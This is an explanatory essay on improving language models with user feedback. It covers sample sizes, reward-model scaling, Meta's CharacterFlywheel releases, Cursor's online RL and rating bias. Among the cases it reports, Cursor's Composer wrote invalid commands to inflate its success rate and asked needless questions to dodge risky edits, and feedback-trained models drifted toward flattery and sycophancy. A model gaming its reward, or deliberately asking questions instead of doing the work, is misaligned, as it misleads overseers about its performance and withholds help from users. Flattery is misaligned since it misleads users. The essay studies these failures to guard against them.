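By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Chance pushes the measured difference above or below the true one, so a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time. To pass 80% of the time, it has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting q₂ − q₁ equal to 2.80 · SE and solving for n gives

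n = 7.85 · [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²

For a relative improvement of 10%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Feedback rate with the old model | Prompts needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, as for hearts | 1,650,000 |
| 0.6%, as for thumbs in Google's coding assistant | 273,000 |
| 1% | 163,000 |
| 17%, as for complaints in follow-ups | 8,000 |

When the rate is low, n is roughly 16 / (q₁ · lift²). For the same lift, a signal that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many prompts, and halving the lift requires four times as many.

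Meta's test, run on one of the busiest chatbots in the world, was only just large enough for the version its developers preferred, the moderate model. Han and colleagues gave each model at least a million prompts. About 228,000 per arm would have been enough to detect the aggressive model's 28% lift, but the moderate model's lift was 9.7%, and a test with a million prompts per arm would detect a true improvement of that size only about 56% of the time.

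Like Meta's confidence intervals, the formula assumes that prompts are independent. But some people send hearts all the time and most never do, so a person's twentieth message reveals less than a first message from someone new. If each user sends k prompts and the outcomes of any two prompts from the same user have a correlation of ρ, the required number of prompts grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) · ρ

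With 20 prompts per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the test on hearts needs 3.2 million prompts per arm instead of 1.65 million. The factor is larger if a few people send most of the messages.

Running the test longer helps only up to a point, because as each user sends more prompts, the evidence per user approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ independent prompts, or 20 in this example. With 10,000 users in each arm, the total can never exceed the equivalent of 200,000 independent prompts, far fewer than the 1.65 million needed. The developer has to find more users or measure something more common than hearts.

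### How much more labels improve the model

More labels make a better reward model, but each addition contributes less than the one before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* was the first careful attempt to measure how far a developer can safely optimise against a reward model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, the true reward followed two curves:

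best-of-N sampling: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how fast errors in the reward model reduce the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true reward under best-of-N sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero. A better reward model that halved β would move the peak to d = 5 and double its height. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods.

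The 2022 experiments used up to 90,000 training comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once added nothing, so a small product can't make up for low traffic by reusing its labels. The threshold is less certain because the team had internal results that contradicted part of the pattern, and its comparisons came from a "gold" reward model whose labels contained no random errors.

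Gao and his co-authors could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest improvement a developer can get over the original policy grows roughly in proportion to

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning resembles picking the best item from a pool. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. The comparisons limit the pool of responses whose quality the developer knows anything about, and K limits how selective the policy can be. A developer who gathers more data without letting the policy move further wastes some of it, and one who lets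 the policy move further without more data invites reward hacking. Aouad and colleagues therefore suggest that K should grow in step with log M.

If that rule holds, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by about 10%. Going from 100,000 to 10 million raises it by about 18%.

To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then measured the highest true reward each small model could achieve with best-of-N sampling. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between runs, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and the tests did not show whether it or √(log M) fit this model better. The evidence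 for slow, logarithmic growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

The curve also held under heavy noise. In one set of runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the judge's true preference, and √(log M) still accounted for about 95% of the variation. Noise at that rate wastes about eight-ninths of the data, according to the factor 1 / (1 − 2e)². But if improvement follows the curve, cutting 300,000 labels to a ninth lowers the achievable improvement by only about 9%. The two calculations don't fit together exactly, because the noise factor assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly, while in these runs they fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm. Still, together they suggest that a busy product can tolerate a good deal of random noise.

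How far the result applies to user feedback is less clear. Each prompt in the experiment came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Feedback from a product usually has one label per prompt, so 300,000 labels could cover nearly 300,000 different requests. That variety might make user feedback more useful than the curve predicts. Variety among users also seemed to help in the WildReward experiments. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with policy training as future work.

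### Fifteen million votes from a forum

The largest published test with human judgments used forum votes instead of chatbot feedback. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project of Alibaba's Qwen team, paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net upvotes as the preferred one. This gave about 15 million preference pairs. The team trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked their loss on test sets from other sources.

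The results depended on what the test measured:

- On tests with deliberately planted flaws, such as a factual error or a polished answer to a different question, every model kept improving as the data grew.
- On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics, coding and expert knowledge, size decided the outcome. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to carry over what it had learned to any of them. The 7-billion model improved a little on two but got worse on some harder ones. Only the 72-billion model improved across the board.
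- On tests of subjective preference, no model improved steadily. The loss soon levelled off or even rose.

The last group included votes from Chatbot Arena, which are the closest of these tests to ordinary users' opinions. Wang and colleagues think style explains part of the result. Early in training, the reward models relied heavily on length, choosing correctly in 82% of pairs where people had preferred the longer answer but in only 57% of pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. With more data, they improved on the second kind without losing accuracy on the first, so length influenced their choices less. Many arena voters favour long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that no longer does will disagree with them more often.

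When the team adjusted the scores for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the arena votes, but more training data still did not help. They suspect the cause is other conflicts between what forum readers and chatbot users value, and leave the question open. Training on feedback from the product's own users would avoid that mismatch. However, those users may also disagree with one another, and more data would not let a single score satisfy people who want opposite things.

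The source of the votes mattered at least as much as their number. In a preliminary comparison, the team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On the benchmark RewardBench, the StackExchange version scored 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics section gave 83.3%. Adding labels from a site where people vote carelessly may make a reward model worse, even if it doubles the number of labels.

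Small products can benefit from this work even though they will never collect 15 million votes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter WorldPM model on three ordinary preference datasets and, for comparison, did the same with a model of equal size that had not been trained on the forum votes. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses to each prompt in Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests for which an AI judge grades the responses.

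| Preference data for fine-tuning | Score without forum votes | Score with forum votes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 72.4 | 74.6 |

A reward model trained first on forum votes and then fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs beat one fine-tuned on 100,000 pairs without the votes. The datasets also differ in quality. The 7,000 pairs came from HelpSteer2, which trained annotators produced under strict controls, so 7,000 clicks from users would probably help less. But the forum votes helped least with the largest dataset, as one would expect if public votes can partly replace a product's own labels.

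### Small, middling and very large products

The table below applies the formulas to products of three sizes. The figures are rough estimates, not published thresholds. They assume that half of all feedback remains after the developer removes what it may not use and filters the rest, and that three in four responses get a follow-up. The last row is based on all messages, split evenly between two models, and ignores repeated prompts from the same user.

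| Time needed | 10,000 messages a day | 1 million a day | 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hearts, at 0.1% of messages | 55 years | 200 days | 2 days |
| 100,000 thumbs ratings, at 0.6% of messages | 9 years | 33 days | 8 hours |
| 100,000 complaints, at 17% of follow-ups | 5 months | 38 hours | 23 minutes |
| A/B test for a 10% rise in hearts | 11 months | 3 days | 47 minutes |

At 10,000 messages a day, clicks are too rare to train a reward model, but about 640 usable complaints arrive each day, which adds up to more than 2,000 in four days. A developer of this size would do best to fine-tune an existing reward model on complaints, perhaps with some bought labels. The choice of test metric matters just as much, because a two-week A/B test could detect a change of about 4% in the rate of complaints, but only a change of about 53% or more in the rate of heart reactions. Repeated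 messages from the same users would raise both minimums.

With a million messages a day, a developer can collect 100,000 thumbs ratings in about a month. Collecting as many hearts takes more than six months, and by then the model will probably have changed. The A/B test becomes practical, although most developers would run it for at least a week to cover working days and weekends. Some subjects may still have too little traffic. If 1% of the messages are about tax, the developer gets 10,000 of those a day and faces the same limits on that subject as the small product does on everything.

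At 100 million messages a day, the number of labels no longer limits a general reward model. By the logarithmic rule, a hundred times as many labels improves the result by less than a fifth. The extra traffic is more useful when the developer divides it by subject or language, because even one that accounts for 1% of messages gets a million a day. The traffic also lets the developer measure very small improvements. Detecting a 1% rise in hearts takes about 158 million prompts per arm. A product of this size receives enough for both arms in a little over three days, while one with 10,000 messages a day would need more than 80 years.

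## Running the cycle in production

User feedback covers only the answers of the model that users rated. Suppose an assistant opens many answers with an apology and users complain. The developer trains a reward model on the complaints, the reward model gives apologies low scores, and further training of the assistant removes the apologies. The new assistant opens with a compliment instead. The old logs contain few compliments, so the reward model's scores for them are little better than guesses, and the developer needs feedback on the new model.

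*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more labels on the old policy's responses would not help. A reward model never fits people's preferences exactly, so training finds the fit with the smallest average error on the responses in the data, which came from the old policy. The best fit for the new policy's responses is different, and even unlimited labels on old responses would not produce it.

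Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same labels but give more weight to pairs that the new policy might have written:

weight = [P_new(A) · P_new(B)] / [P_old(A) · P_old(B)]

where P is the probability that a policy gives to a response. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair counts 1.5 times. The team tested this on summarisation, with a large reward model in place of human judges. A model with one billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% of the time with two rounds of reweighting.

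The weights probably explain only part of that gain. To stop a few pairs from dominating, the team raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, so the policy can move further. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting can keep old labels useful for longer, but it is a poor replacement for collecting new ones.

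### Labels have to keep arriving

A developer who collects new labels after each update creates a loop in which the current policy generates the data for the next reward model, and that reward model then shapes the next policy (*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, 2026).

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this loop four times with small models, again using a larger reward model as the judge. Each round added labels on responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy moved far from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

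Training the reward model on every batch collected so far worked better than training it on the newest batch alone, partly because the combined set was four times as large by the fourth round. Old labels therefore still help, as long as new ones are added. Restarting the policy each round from the original fine-tuned model gave the most reliable results, because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next.

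More frequent updates can also make each label more useful. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a 9-billion-parameter model and its reward model after every 64 simulated choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched a model trained once on 200,000. Frequent updates do not explain all of this tenfold reduction, because the method also used an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to decide which two responses to compare. A product that shows one response at a time could not do this. The team also projected that a million choices would match a billion, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

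The previous section asked how long a product needs to collect a given number of labels. A developer who releases new models on a schedule has to turn the question round. If each release needs L new labels and releases are T days apart, the product needs

messages per day = L / (T · p · f · s)

where p, f and s are again the shares of messages that the developer may use, that attract feedback, and whose feedback survives filtering. Suppose that users rate 0.6% of messages and half of those ratings are usable. For 100,000 new labels a month, the product needs about 1.1 million messages a day. For 100,000 new labels every five hours, it needs 160 million. Since older batches keep some of their value, L can be smaller than the first training set, but it cannot be zero.

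*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected data for its reward models in weekly batches, and that the models' accuracy was still rising as Meta added more data.

### One turn of CharacterFlywheel

Meta has since published a much fuller account of how it runs the loop in a commercial product. Its CharacterFlywheel models power a feature of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that lets people create AI characters and chat with them. Between March 2024 and March 2025, Meta built 15 versions. It used the first seven for internal tests and small trials, then released the other eight to the public at intervals of 19 to 41 days.

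Each round begins with conversations from the latest model. The team first applies privacy and safety filters, then embeds the remaining prompts, groups similar ones and discards near-duplicates. In what remains, no character may account for more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% of the samples must be opening turns. The team also balances languages, regions, conversation lengths and people's reasons for chatting.

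These conversations come from users, but trained annotators make most of the judgments. An annotator reads the character's description, the conversation and two possible replies, and picks the more engaging one. Annotators also rewrite poor replies and flag needless refusals and stock phrases. In other sessions, they chat with the characters and judge each reply as it comes. The team drops reply pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model cannot rely on those differences.

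Nie and colleagues train two kinds of reward model on the pairs. One is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to score each response separately, and it guides reinforcement learning. The other compares both responses and predicts which one is preferred. Both help evaluate new models, since a policy that exploits the weaknesses of one may still score badly on the other. Smaller classifiers, trained on users' behaviour, predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up, a heart or a written comment, or will send another message within ten minutes.

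The next step is rejection sampling. For each prompt, the team picks a suitable model from a pool that includes models larger than the one it deploys, generates several responses, and keeps the best if its score passes a threshold. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on these responses and other data, then applies a small amount of DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates only the final response to a logged conversation, so the team doesn't have to simulate a user.

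For this last stage, Meta's team now looks for prompts where scores vary widely between responses. The policy learns most from these prompts, because it cannot learn which response is better when all of them score the same. Many developers instead pick the prompts on which the model's average score is lowest. In Meta's data, long conversations got low scores whatever the quality of the replies, so this rule selected role-play and romance four times too often.

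Prompts can also undo work on the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from responses before scoring them, so emojis could not earn reward directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the prompts, and they now clean the prompts as well.

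The cycle ends with a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in the test during which a user was active, averaged over all users. Engagement depth is a total for each user, such as messages sent, averaged over only the users who were active at all. Depth alone can mislead, because it would rise if a new model drove away people who write little.

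### Eight public releases

The table shows the A/B results for each public version. It also shows how often two of Meta's reward models scored the new version higher than the old one. One reward model was trained on conversations from internal testing and the other on user traffic. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Version and date | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal reward model | Win rate, user-traffic reward model |
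|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, August 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9, September 2024 | +1.73%* | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10, September 2024 | +2.09%* | +3.8%* | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11, October 2024 | +4.47%* | +18.2%* | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12, November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13, January 2025 | +2.12%* | +19.4%* | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14, February 2025 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 57.3% | 68.1% |
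| 15, March 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0%* | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues report gains in both breadth and depth for seven of the eight releases, up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. That count includes version 8, where breadth fell slightly, though by less than the margin of error. Each measure rose in seven releases, and both rose in six.

These gains came partly from image generation, not only from better training on feedback. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, and the team's own test found that this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, nearly all of that version's gain. In version 10, the model began to add images without being asked, which the team calls the main cause of that release's gains. A one-week test is also short enough that novelty may make a new style look better than it would after a month.

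Version 12 is the most informative release. The reward model trained on user traffic scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest figure in the series, but the internal reward model did so in only 43.7%. With real users, breadth did not change and depth fell. The team concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy toward outputs that the user-traffic model could not score reliably. It set a target of 60% for win rates and a ceiling of 65%.

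The ceiling fits the team's own results poorly. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user traffic, and they brought the two largest gains in breadth. Version 14 came after the team had adopted the rule. Version 12 stands out because the two reward models disagreed by 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14 and less for all the others. The team also treats such a gap as a warning, and it looks like a better one than the ceiling, though a single failure in eight releases is not enough to calibrate any threshold.

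The project's goal was engagement, so these lifts do not measure whether the characters gave accurate answers or whether people were better off for talking to them. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions did fall, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, according to an AI judge. But version 7 solved only 50.5% of problems on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama baseline, and 66.6% on a programming benchmark, compared with 86.0%. That loss may be acceptable in a companion, but probably not in a general assistant.

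### How quickly the reward models aged

Nie and colleagues also measured how accurate each reward model was on later data. They trained a series of models, each on all the annotators' comparisons up to a certain date, and tested every model on every batch. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on comparisons from logged conversations.

| Latest batch in the training data | September test | October test | November test | December test |
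|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model was right 72.5% of the time on its own batch and 57.2% on a batch from less than a month later. Chance is 50%, so it had lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. On comparisons from live chats between annotators and characters, accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55%. Retraining with the December batch raised accuracy on that batch to 74.2% for logged conversations and 66.9% for live chats. It did not reduce accuracy on the older batches, which is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that a developer should keep old data.

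However, the September model's accuracy dropped at once and then stayed level for two months, which does not look like gradual decay. If the policy's steady movement were the only cause, the model should have done worse on the December batch than on the October one. Batches may also differ in other ways, such as the characters they cover or the product's features at the time, and a test set drawn from the same batch as the training data shares those peculiarities. Nie and colleagues say that each batch seems to capture distinct preferences, even though they kept the annotators' guidelines almost constant. For planning, the size of the drop matters more than its cause, because a reward model that scores well on held-out data from its own batch may be close to useless a month later.

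Newer prompts help even when the judgments stay the same. Meta trained two copies of one model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. A prompt here is a whole conversation, including the character's previous replies, so with an old prompt the policy has to continue in the style of a model that nobody uses any more. Researchers call data from the current model on-policy. Meta's prompts were near-policy, meaning they came from the current model or a very recent one. Users' interests may also have changed between the two sets of prompts, and the test cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the change of model.

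Another experiment is relevant to how many judgments each comparison needs. Three annotators judged the same pairs from user traffic. The team trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one of the three labels picked at random for each pair. It then tested both models and a baseline trained without this data.

| Training data | Accuracy on randomly picked labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
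|---|---|---|
| None of these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

One noisy label per pair worked as well as unanimous agreement for training, but not for testing. On unanimous test labels, both models beat the baseline by about four points, but on single labels one of them appeared to have learned nothing. Label noise shrinks such gaps, as the previous section showed, and when 30% of the test labels are wrong, a gain of four points is measured as 1.6. A developer with a limited budget for annotators should therefore collect repeat judgments for the test set. Users almost never rate the same response twice, so their feedback may be good enough to train on and still too noisy to show whether the training worked. Nie and colleagues caution that they studied engagement, which is a matter of taste, and that labels for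 factual accuracy may need stricter agreement.

### A smaller part for user signals

Meta had millions of real interactions to learn from but made only minor use of users' ratings and reactions in training. In a small study, the classifiers for thumbs-up and for continued conversation mostly matched the main reward model on which versions were better. The team still decided not to use the classifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

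- Users seldom rate a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer and rate that, so the classifier favours long answers over questions.
- Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, so the classifier rewards thanks, flattery and good wishes. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. The classifier can predict many ratings by recognising the kind of conversation.
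- A user who was already happy is likely to rate the next reply well. The classifier therefore learns to read the user's mood from earlier turns.

The kind of conversation and the user's mood are the same for every candidate reply to a given prompt, so their effect on the classifier's score largely cancels when the optimiser compares the candidates. Relying on these clues wastes the classifier's capacity and makes it a weak judge, but the policy cannot gain much by exploiting them. Length and flattery are more dangerous because they are features of the reply, so the policy can produce more of both to raise its score. Meta's earlier model trained on heart reactions failed in a similar way, by producing too many goodbyes.

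The team kept the two classifiers as extra scores for ranking candidates in rejection sampling. This limits the harm, because picking the best of a fixed set of responses can move the policy only a limited distance from where it started. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection thousands of times, so small biases accumulate. Nie and colleagues call the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question. They based their decision on these observations and the failure of version 12, and did not publish an A/B test of a model trained directly on the classifiers.

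### Code completion: an answer to almost every suggestion

Users rate few chat messages, but programmers respond to nearly every code suggestion by accepting it or typing past it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has used these responses in two products. The results below are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes the first product. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs at every keystroke or cursor movement and handles over 400 million requests a day. Many of these produce no suggestion, because a programmer's next step is often impossible to guess and a wrong suggestion is distracting.

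The reward has to teach the model when to stay silent. In the simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A developer who wanted a threshold of 40% would set the reward at 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on edits elsewhere in the code. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, reportedly used a separate small model to hide suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor chose to change the model that writes the suggestions, since that model already has much more information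 about the code.

This pipeline has no reward model. The user's action is the reward, and the update follows from a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of the average reward = average of [ reward · ∇ log P(action | code) ]

Here the action is a suggestion or silence, and ∇ log P is the change to the model's parameters that would make that action more likely. Training makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The equation holds only if the average is over actions the current model chose. After one update, the logged actions come from the previous model, so strictly the company needs a new set. Cursor therefore deploys each new checkpoint (a saved state of the model) to users and collects the data for the next step within 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is roughly 25 to 33 million requests per step.

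The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Almost all the benefit is that users see fewer bad suggestions. If users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%. That helps someone trying to concentrate, but it does not show that the model became better at writing code.

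Acceptance is also recorded early, and a programmer may delete an accepted suggestion a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. It reports a 20% rise in this count for a new Copilot model, along with a 12% higher acceptance rate.

### Composer: a new model every five hours

Cursor's second system, Composer, is an agent that edits several files, runs commands and answers questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains why the company trains it on live use as well as in simulation. Engineers can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but simulating the programmer is much harder.

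Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and runs a set of tests to catch anything that has become worse. If the new checkpoint passes, Cursor releases it to users. The process takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the model being trained. Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say they need large batches to see any progress.

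In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster. The changes in edits and follow-ups are small, and outsiders cannot tell how precise they are without the underlying rates or the number of users. Both measures still reflect usefulness more closely than Meta's. Programmers seldom keep code just because it was pleasant, although they may keep code with a fault they did not notice.

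Composer also learned two ways to earn reward without doing better work. One was to write invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer uses tools by writing commands in a set format, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command. If the model would fail at 40 tasks in 100 and wrote an invalid command on half of those, Cursor would count 60 successes in 80 tasks, or 75% instead of 60%, though users had received no more help. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

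The other route exploited the reward for edits. The model could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions whenever an edit looked risky. Some of those questions were useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the formula. A reward of zero for silence is right for Tab, where the programmer loses nothing if no suggestion appears, but someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug is worse off when it only asks questions. Meta's thumbs classifier had the opposite bias and undervalued clarifying questions, also because of which responses users judged.

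Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use because real users who want to finish their work will not put up with it. Their examples only partly support this. They say they discovered that the model was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it made edits. The reward already included users' reactions, yet it had encouraged the behaviour. Short cycles help in a different way, because a team that updates every five hours can correct a bad reward the same day. But if nobody is monitoring the right metric, the team may release several updates trained on that reward in a day.

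The speed of the loop depends on how soon users respond. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours at a time, and by the time a user has judged such a task, the company may already have replaced the checkpoint that did it. The same users would also produce fewer labels a day, but each label would be based on a finished result and should be more reliable. By the noise formula in the previous section, a label that is wrong 10% of the time is worth 16 labels that are wrong 40% of the time, so a developer could manage with many fewer. Cursor has not published error rates for either kind of feedback.

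## Errors that more users do not remove

A busy product can tolerate labels that are wrong 40% of the time if the errors are random. When they all lean the same way, extra users only make the developer surer of the wrong answer. Take a question that an assistant can answer in two ways. Of the people who rate the answers, 10% like a blunt, correct one and 12% like a flattering, wrong one. With n ratings of each, the gap measured in standard errors is

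z = 0.02 / √( [0.10 · 0.90 + 0.12 · 0.88] / n )

| Ratings of each answer | z | Correct answer ahead | Tie | Flattering answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 29% | 8% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 4.52 | 3 times in a million | almost never | almost always |

With 100 ratings of each, the developer has a fair chance of getting the right order by luck. With 10,000, that chance has gone.

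The expected squared error of such a measurement is the square of the bias plus the variance divided by n, and only the variance term shrinks as n grows. If users who knew the facts would favour the correct answer by 12% to 10%, the bias in the measured gap is four percentage points. The typical error is then 6.0 points with 100 ratings of each answer, and 4.0 points with either 10,000 or a million.

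Training can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. A reward model that learned these approval rates perfectly would score the flattering answer 0.2 higher. Under the objective in the first section, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β). At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that gap multiplies the flattering answer's probability relative to the correct one by about 28,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction. In the experiments behind the over-optimisation curves in the section on traffic, better reward models brought the policy closer to the truth because the judge was right by definition. The same may not happen with user feedback, because users can approve of wrong answers.

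### Answers that users cannot check

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can judge whether the reply is clear, polite and confident, but usually not whether it is true, so their thumbs-up usually reflects how the reply is written.

Opinions are hard to check too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. Participants described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about equally often in both cases.

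Other answers turn out badly only after the user has rated them. *Who's in Charge?* looks for this problem in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. An AI classifier flagged conversations that might lead users to believe something false, leave a moral judgment to Claude, or act against their own values. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

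Approval depended on whether the user had noticed any harm. The share of thumbs-up was still above average where the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. It was far below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that did not fit their values, and many of those users expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say it didn't sound like them. A rating given before they sent the message could not have reflected that regret.

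This comparison is observational. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers also tested whether a reward model reproduces this preference. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such responses, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best answer. Picking from more candidates did not much change the share of problem responses. The reward model did not favour them as strongly as the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it did not filter them out.

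Users' ratings are still the only direct evidence of what users value, and on some questions the user is the best judge available. A programmer knows whether the code ran, and the person who asked for a condolence letter knows whether it sounds like them. Hired annotators can't always check facts either, as Anthropic found when its crowdworkers preferred responses with broken links. A developer can give users' ratings more weight on tone and less on medicine. For advice, the developer can ask users to rate it again a week later. This would produce fewer labels, but they would reflect some of the advice's consequences.

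### The people who respond

Even if every rating is correct, the ratings can mislead, because most users never give one. Suppose 80% of 100,000 answers satisfy their readers. Satisfied readers rate 0.5% of the answers they get, and dissatisfied readers rate 2%. The log then contains 400 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, so approval appears to be 50%. A worse product, in which half the readers are satisfied and everyone rates 0.8% of answers, would produce the same log. Ten times the traffic would give 4,000 ratings of each kind for either product, which would not help the developer tell them apart.

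The mix of people and complaints can also change over time. In the Claude data, the share of flagged conversations rose during the year. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant had changed, users had grown more willing to confide in it, or different people were leaving ratings. They point out that as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback.

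An item's position on the screen also affects the feedback it gets. Search engine users look at and click the first result more often than the fourth, even when the fourth is better. Researchers call this position bias. In a side-by-side vote, a developer can cancel it by randomly choosing which response appears on the left. Constantly shuffling search results would annoy users, so researchers developed a way to correct the click data afterwards.

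### Weighting the responses that arrive

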